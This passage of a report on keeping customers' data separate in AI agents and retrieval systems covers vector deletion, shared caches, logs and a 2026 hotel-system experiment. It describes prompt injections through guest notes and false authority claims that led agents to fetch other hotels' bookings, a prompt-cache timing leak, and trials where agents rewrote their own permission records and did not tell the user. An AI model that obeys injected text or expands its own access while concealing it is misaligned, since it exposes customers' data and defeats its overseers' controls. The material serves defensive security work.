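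Deletion is hardest in the shared index. Han and colleagues warn that removing many vectors from one graph can cut the links that searches depend on and force a full rebuild. Das and colleagues' system first marks a deleted vector so that searches skip it, then removes it from the index in a later merge, so the data is still there after the customer sees it disappear. Deletion by label will also miss any vector saved with a missing or wrong label, and nobody is likely to find that vector because ordinary filtered searches for that customer never return it.

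A company that keeps documents and vectors in different services has to delete from both. *Beyond Similarity Search* reports that a set-up with separate services needed about 1,800 lines of code to keep them synchronised, compared with 120 for PostgreSQL alone. It identifies seven ways the services could become inconsistent, one of which could leave a deleted contract searchable.

Encrypting each customer's data with a separate key makes deletion more reliable, because destroying the key also makes old backups unreadable. The vectors need encrypting as well as the text, since an attacker may be able to reconstruct much of a passage from its vector. But if the search service can use every key, a forgotten filter can still leak data, because the service will decrypt whatever it finds. The service should receive only the key of the customer whose request it is handling.

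### What separation costs

In tests by Jin and colleagues on a public collection of photographs, giving each tenant its own index made searches 37.2 times faster on average than filtering a shared one, but used 10.1 times more memory. The memory figure is a poor guide for the invoicing company because its customers share no documents. In the photograph collection, about ten tenants could see the average item, so separate indexes stored many items several times. For the invoicing company, separate indexes would store each document once and add only the overhead of running many small indexes.

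Some material is meant for every customer. If the company copied its 300 help articles into 4,000 customer indexes, it would store 1.2 million copies. Instead, it can keep the articles in one common index, search that and the customer's own index, and combine the results. Neither search needs a filter.

Later research looks mostly at access within one organisation, where employees' permissions overlap. *HONEYBEE* (2025) describes a system that divides documents into partitions according to which roles may read them, and copies some documents into several partitions. Its searches were up to 13.5 times faster than with PostgreSQL's row-level security, using 1.24 times the memory. They were about as fast as with a separate index for each role, using 90.4% less additional memory. The tests used a million rows of Wikipedia text with generated permissions, and the system's advantage was smaller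 when permissions were random than when they followed a company's structure.

In Han and colleagues' tests, their own system, VEDA, was 8.7 to 42.6 times faster than HoneyBee when each query came from a single role. An independent comparison would be more convincing. Han and colleagues also found that one shared index with a filter is more efficient for users who are allowed to see a large part of the collection.

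These gains probably matter little to a single support agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model, but they could lower the bill for a service that handles millions of searches. Both systems can also save memory by storing documents in a partition where some users aren't allowed to read them, so they still depend on a filter. That may be acceptable between colleagues, but a company that wants hard isolation between customers shouldn't accept it.

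Separate databases also take more staff time. If an upgrade takes two minutes per database, upgrading 4,000 one after another takes 133 hours, though the company can run many upgrades at once. Answering a question about all customers, such as whether a billing fault has affected others, means querying all 4,000 databases. A reasonable compromise is to keep most customers in partitions and give separate databases to the few whose contracts or regulators require them.

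### Shared caches

Several customers' data can also be held together in stores that few people think of as databases, such as prompt caches. AI providers save some of the computation a model does on a prompt and reuse it when a later request begins with the same text, so the response starts sooner.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used these differences in speed to test whether providers shared cached work between customers, and found caches shared by all users at seven providers, including OpenAI. An attacker could therefore send a guess at another company's prompt and learn from a fast response that somebody had recently sent the same text. This leaks much less than a forgotten filter, because the attacker can only confirm a guess and never sees the prompt or the answer. It matters most when there are few possibilities to try, for example if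 a standard takeover letter could name any of five companies.

Most providers have since moved to a separate cache for each account or organisation, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). The paper investigates whether OpenRouter, a gateway that passes many users' requests to AI providers, undoes this protection by sending the requests under shared credentials. The provider would then treat thousands of organisations as one.

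The invoicing company has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its application uses one key with the AI provider for all 4,000 customers, and a cache separated by organisation doesn't separate them. The company can fix this by adding a random code for each customer to the prompt, after the standing instructions and before any customer data. The provider can still reuse its work on the instructions, which are the same for everyone, but nothing after the code will match another customer's request.

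An answer cache carries a greater risk because it returns text. To save money, the application stores each question with its answer and reuses the answer when a similar question arrives, often comparing vectors to find a match. If one customer asks "How much do we still owe this month?" and another asks the same an hour later, the second may receive the first one's balance. This can happen without an attack, and the database's access rules never apply because the application doesn't query the database.

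The cache should therefore store answers separately for each customer and, within a customer, for each set of permissions. Otherwise, a junior employee may receive an answer written for the finance director. The simplest safe rule is to cache only answers drawn entirely from public material, such as the help articles. That material probably also covers the questions customers repeat most often.

### Logs and trained models

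An agent's logs may contain the user's question, the passages it retrieved and its reply, so one log file can hold extracts from every customer's documents. Support engineers and outside monitoring services often have access to the logs but not the database. When a customer leaves, the company running the agent may delete that customer's index but keep passages from its contracts in the logs for another year.

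Logging less would make incidents harder to investigate. Asana could offer customers records of their own users' activity only because it had kept them. A company can record document numbers instead of passages, label each entry by customer and delete entries on a schedule. An investigator could then see that the agent had opened another customer's contract, but the log would not contain a copy of it.

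Customers' data is harder to separate in a trained model than in an index, because a model has no rows to filter or delete. If the invoicing company trains one model on all its customers' tickets, the model may repeat one customer's details to another. When a customer leaves, removing its data generally means retraining the model without it.

*Succeeding at Scale* (2026) describes a search setup that avoids this. Each customer has its own index, and all customers share a base model that converts text into vectors. Each customer also has an adapter, a small set of extra model weights trained only on that customer's queries, which the system switches on for that customer's questions. Training an adapter doesn't change the documents' vectors, so the company doesn't have to rebuild the index. When a customer leaves, the company deletes that customer's index and adapter.

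The researchers simulated customers with three collections of business, scientific and financial text, and did not test whether data leaks. Still, the design limits the damage from some errors. If the system switched on the wrong adapter but searched the right index, the customer would get a poorly ordered list of its own documents. The wrong adapter would be a bigger problem for a company that fine-tunes the model that writes the replies, because the replies could include what the model had learned from another customer.

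### When customers need separate hardware

Separate databases can still run on the same machines. Han and colleagues write that regulations such as the EU AI Act make isolation in vector databases a compliance requirement, but the Act doesn't prescribe how to lay out an index. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires providers to separate their customers logically, which software can do.

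The US Department of Defense requires cloud providers to keep sensitive unclassified information in its Impact Level 5 category physically separate from customers outside the federal government. Other customers can ask for physical separation in a contract, and some banks and public bodies do. They should ask which components the promise covers, because a supplier could give a bank its own database server and still send its requests through the same connector, answer cache and log service as everyone else's.

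## Taking the choice of customer away from the model: a 2026 experiment

Giving each customer a separate database does little good if a single connector opens whichever one the model specifies. In many shared services, the model puts a customer number in its tool call, and the tool checks that the user may see that customer's data. Baig and colleagues argue that this check isn't enough when a model supplies the number. They tested an alternative on the hotel management system of Fandaqah, a Saudi company where three of the four researchers work.

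### A check that passes when it shouldn't

Suppose Rana works for an operator that runs 40 hotels, all on one booking system. Each hotel is a tenant, and Rana is allowed to see all 40. She asks her agent to draft a reply to a guest who has complained about a stay in Jeddah. The agent has a tool called `get_reservations`, which takes a hotel number, checks that Rana has access to that hotel and returns its bookings.

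A prompt injection in the guest's note on the booking makes the model request the Riyadh hotel's bookings as well. The check passes because Rana is allowed to see that hotel, and details of its guests end up in the draft.

Baig and colleagues call this design parameter-mediated authorisation. It works for ordinary software because the program's code determines which hotel it requests, so an attacker would have to change the code or steal a credential. An attacker can influence an agent's choice just by getting text in front of the model. The researchers call such an agent a stochastic deputy, after Hardy's confused deputy, and define it by three conditions:

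- It has authority over more than the current request needs, and it selects what to use. Rana's agent may read 40 hotels' bookings to answer a question about one.
- Nothing guarantees that it selects correctly, and the same input can lead to different choices.
- Instructions and data reach it through one channel. Rana's question and the guest's note are a single text to the model.

As the first section explained, developers cannot solve the problem by teaching the agent to check whose authority it is using, because of the shared channel. No number of successful tests can prove that the agent will always choose correctly. The definition is slightly too narrow for the argument, because a guest could also mislead a model that always gave the same output for the same input.

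The researchers express the data at risk as

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), taken over every *t* in *E*(*p*)

Here *p* is the person the agent acts for, *E*(*p*) is the set of customers that person may access, Rows(*t*) is all the data of customer *t*, and ⋃ combines the sets. If each hotel has 5,000 bookings, one successful injection through Rana's agent could reach 200,000 bookings, although her question concerned 5,000 at most. Through the agent of a receptionist who may see only the Jeddah hotel, it could reach 5,000. The check still keeps both agents out of other operators' hotels.

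### Five rules that don't depend on the model

Baig and colleagues base their design on five invariants, which are properties the system should keep whatever the model does:

1. No tool accepts an argument that selects a customer. The model can ask for bookings from a certain date, but it has nowhere to put a hotel number.
2. The list of permitted customers comes only from a signed token. The server checks the identity provider's signature and ignores any other statement about who is asking.
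3. A layer below the tools adds the customer filter to every query, so a developer who writes a new tool can't leave it out.
4. The filter covers every table that a query uses, and the same layer checks the user's role before the query runs.
5. All results pass through one function that removes personal data the task doesn't need.

The invoicing company could apply the first rule to `get_invoices`. When Dana opens a ticket, the application would read the account number from the ticketing system's record and pass it to the function. The model would call the function without an account number, so a hostile ticket couldn't change which account's invoices it returns. This is close to the capabilities Hardy preferred.

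The rule about covering every table is the easiest to miss. Suppose a query lists the Jeddah hotel's bookings next to each guest's contact record. A filter on the bookings table doesn't limit the contact records, and at Fandaqah a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created. About two fifths of the audited links between tables crossed from one customer to another at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of rows crossed, and every such record the researchers inspected contained a name and a telephone number. These rates come from one company's data, but another company can run the same count on its own tables before it connects an agent.

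The function that filters results masks telephone numbers and email addresses and shortens dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible because a front desk needs them. Nobody can switch the function off. In a test on 500 randomly chosen records, it let no telephone number or email address through. But it uses column names to decide what to mask, so it would miss a telephone number that a receptionist typed into a "notes" column.

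### Filtering in the database or in application code

A company can put the customer filter in the database engine or in its own application code. In the first design, the agent's database account can open only views, not tables, and each view returns rows only for the hotels permitted in that session. Databases with row-level security can do the same with a rule on the table, but Fandaqah uses MySQL, which lacks that feature.

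In the second design, every query has to go through a single application module, which always adds the filter. If a developer tries to send plain SQL instead, the program stops with an error, but the database itself imposes no restrictions.

| | Filter in the database engine | Filter in application code |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the filter | The view applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
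| Some code connects without using the module | The database refuses the query | That code can read every customer's rows |
| Changes to the live database | A view for each table, and new restricted accounts | None |

The second row matters most because a single maintenance script that opens its own connection can expose all the hotels under the application design, but would fail under the database design. Baig and colleagues consider the database design stronger, but Fandaqah's live system uses the application design because changing the production database requires formal approval. The researchers saw the database refuse a query, but only on a local copy. They analysed the server's code and found that every tool that reads the database goes through the module. The company would have to repeat that analysis whenever somebody adds a tool.

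The database design is also weaker on MySQL, which, unlike SQL Server, cannot lock the list of permitted hotels for the length of a session. An attacker who could run commands over the connection could therefore change the list. How well a company can contain its agents depends partly on which database it uses, and it may have made that choice years before.

Both designs must not pass a connection from one user to the next, because the connection may still carry the previous user's list. Applications commonly reuse connections to save time. Fandaqah opens a new one for each request, which took 638 milliseconds, compared with 30 for a typical query. The researchers measured this over a VPN, so a server next to its database would lose less time.

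### What the agents did

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials to see what agents do with and without a customer argument. The test user could see three hotels and was working on one. The researchers counted a leak whenever a tool returned a row from another hotel, and they took this from the server's log, not from the agent's own account. The trials compared three set-ups:

- The tool took a hotel number and checked it against the user's permissions.
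- The tool took no hotel number, and the session determined the hotel.
- The tool took a hotel number, and the agent also had a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data.

Apart from a few control trials, each agent received one of three kinds of request: an ordinary business request from the user to compare the hotel with another, a false directive that claimed special authority, or an instruction hidden in a guest's note. The eight model configurations came from five providers. The table shows how often agents with the checked hotel number and no standing instruction retrieved another hotel's rows.

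| Model | Business request | False directive | Guest's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

With the business request, agents tried to read another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool returned the data every time. This is the main result, but the tool's acceptance follows almost by definition, since its check accepts any hotel the user may see. It's also debatable whether the 26 cases are leaks, because the request came in the user's own message and the user had permission to see both hotels. The cases do show that the check can't limit an agent to the hotel its user is working on.

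The false directives and guest notes are better evidence of harm because in those cases someone without authority steers the agent. The tool served all 46 of those attempts too. GPT-5.4 mini followed every false directive, while the GPT-5.6 versions from the same company followed none. A business that switches models may therefore change its failure rate without changing its own code.

Claude Opus 5 served all 18 business requests without the standing instruction and none of the 18 with it, though 18 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The GPT-5.6 versions had no reported leaks under the instruction, but they had also refused without it. The instruction was not tested on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the models most likely to need it.

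When the tool had no hotel argument, no agent obtained another hotel's rows through it. This is solid evidence for the business request, because several of the same models had retrieved the rows when they could name a hotel. The trials with false directives and guest notes add little, because the researchers ran them only on Claude and GPT-5.6, which had resisted the same attacks with the weakest tool. The researchers count 108 such trials without a leak across the other two set-ups, but half of these kept the hotel argument.

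### Agents that changed their own permissions

The test system stored the record of each session's permitted hotel where some agents could write to it. In 12 of the 56 trials that combined the business request with the tool that took no hotel number, an agent changed that record and obtained the other hotel's bookings. Gemini accounted for 11 of the 12 and GPT-5.4 mini for one. None of these agents told the user what it had done.

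Removing the argument is therefore not enough if the agent can rewrite the permissions that replace it. The full design prevents this with a signed token, because changing the token's contents invalidates the signature. Baig and colleagues sent Fandaqah's live server seven requests with missing, altered or unsigned credentials, and it refused them all. They didn't create a valid token to test whether the server would accept it.

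All 12 agents could use the computer for more than calling the booking tools. The initial hypothesis was that this explained the result, so the experiment ran Claude Opus 5 with and without the extra access. The access made no difference in 15 trials of each kind. Extra access makes the bypass possible, but the model determines whether it happens. A company can't control how the next version of a model will behave, but it can decide whether the agent runs on a machine where it can reach the connector's files. The agent at PocketOS found its key in a stray file of this kind.

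The trials also exposed a weakness in logging. Some agents used a session that belonged to a different trial, and their requests were logged under that trial, so the researchers had to correct their results. If a log records only the credential a request carries, a request made with someone else's credential will be attributed to the wrong party.

### What the filter costs

A database finds one hotel's bookings quickly by looking up the hotel's number in an index. Rana's filter has to accept any of 40 numbers. To keep the application from controlling that list, a developer might store it in the session and have a database function test whether each booking's hotel is on it. But the database can't look up the function's result in the index, so it tests every row.

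On Fandaqah's largest indexed table, with a list of three hotels, the slowest version of this took 5,781 milliseconds. Joining the bookings to a small temporary table made from the list returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, because the database could look up each hotel in turn. A query with the list written directly into it took 81 milliseconds, but the application would have to write the list each time. The join helps only where a table has an index on the hotel number, and about a fifth of the tables that Fandaqah's tools may use had none.

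So the 57-fold ratio measures the effect of a database design mistake, which Fandaqah's users never experienced. Their live system filters in application code, and with three hotels its queries took about 452 milliseconds, against 65 for the filter alone. Most of the difference came from a second filter, which hides deleted records and has no suitable index. When the list grew from 10 hotels to 15, the database switched to another way of running the query, and the time jumped from about one second to ten. The views took 1.5 seconds with 20 hotels.

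Rana, with 40, would probably wait more than ten seconds for each query, or over a minute if her agent made six. Baig and colleagues think one more index would fix both problems, but they could not add it to the read-only copy they were measuring.

The filter can also make answers wrong. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no customer recorded, so the filter hid them from everybody. Hiding them is the safe choice, but an agent that totals Rana's income from such a table could give her a figure that is far too low without warning her.

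### How far others support the design

The evidence comes from a preprint about one company's system. Baig and colleagues argue step by step that the design is secure, but they have no machine-checked proof that the code follows the design. They tested the live system with one real user's permissions and did not compare it with a rival design on the same data. They are unusually open about these limits, and they withdraw several of their earlier claims about speed. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or published a criticism of it yet.

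Cloud providers recommend similar designs, which supports the general approach but not the experiment's figures. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent for sales and finance staff. When an employee signs in, the identity provider puts their department in a signed token. AWS exchanges the token for credentials that last 15 minutes and give access only to that department's part of the database. The agent's own account can't read the database at all, so a manipulated agent can't use that account to get broader access.

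The same guide's access control is weaker for document search, where the agent's code adds the department filter because AWS's permission system can't check it. AWS acknowledges this limit and suggests a separate document collection for each department if a company needs stricter isolation.

Other products replace the argument instead of removing it. Google's *AuthServices*, part of the documentation for its database connector, describes "authenticated parameters", whose values the connector takes from the user's identity token, whatever the model wrote. An example in Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* fills in the customer's number this way. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes passing the signed-in user's details to the database, which can then filter rows and record who made the request.

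Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views* extends the idea to SQL that a model writes. The application supplies the user's identity, and the view returns only that user's rows, however the model words the query. An analyst could ask questions that no fixed function covers, without giving the agent access to the whole table. The protection depends on the application supplying the right identity, and some queries that call custom database functions won't run.

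These guides explain how to build the designs but don't report attacks on them, so the 373 trials are still useful despite their limits. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* does warn against the underlying mistake, which is checking the values that users enter while trusting those that the model generates.

### The operator's other 39 hotels

The design guarantees that an agent returns only rows belonging to customers its user may access. For Rana, that is all 40 hotels, the same set as in the formula for reachable data. The full design would stop her agent from reading another operator's bookings even if a developer forgot a filter, but it wouldn't stop the guest in Jeddah from obtaining details of guests in Riyadh.

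The experiment makes the design look stronger than it is because its sessions without a hotel argument covered a single hotel, while the design's filter accepts every hotel in the token. When a tool has to work on one hotel, Baig and colleagues let the agent choose from a list of the user's hotels and check the choice on the server, which brings back the check they warn about. They acknowledge that meeting their goal doesn't confine an agent to the customer intended for a session, and that a query about the wrong permitted hotel looks the same in the log as a correct one.

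A company can close this gap with a narrow token like the one described earlier, limited to one hotel. Rana would choose the hotel from a menu in the application, outside the model. This would cut the reachable data from 200,000 bookings to 5,000. The database could also look up a single number in its index, which avoids the difficulty with lists.

Rana could no longer ask, in the same session, which of her hotels had the most cancellations last month. She could open a separate session for that question, covering all 40 hotels but returning only totals, and keep guests' notes out of it so that no guest's text reaches an agent with access to every hotel.
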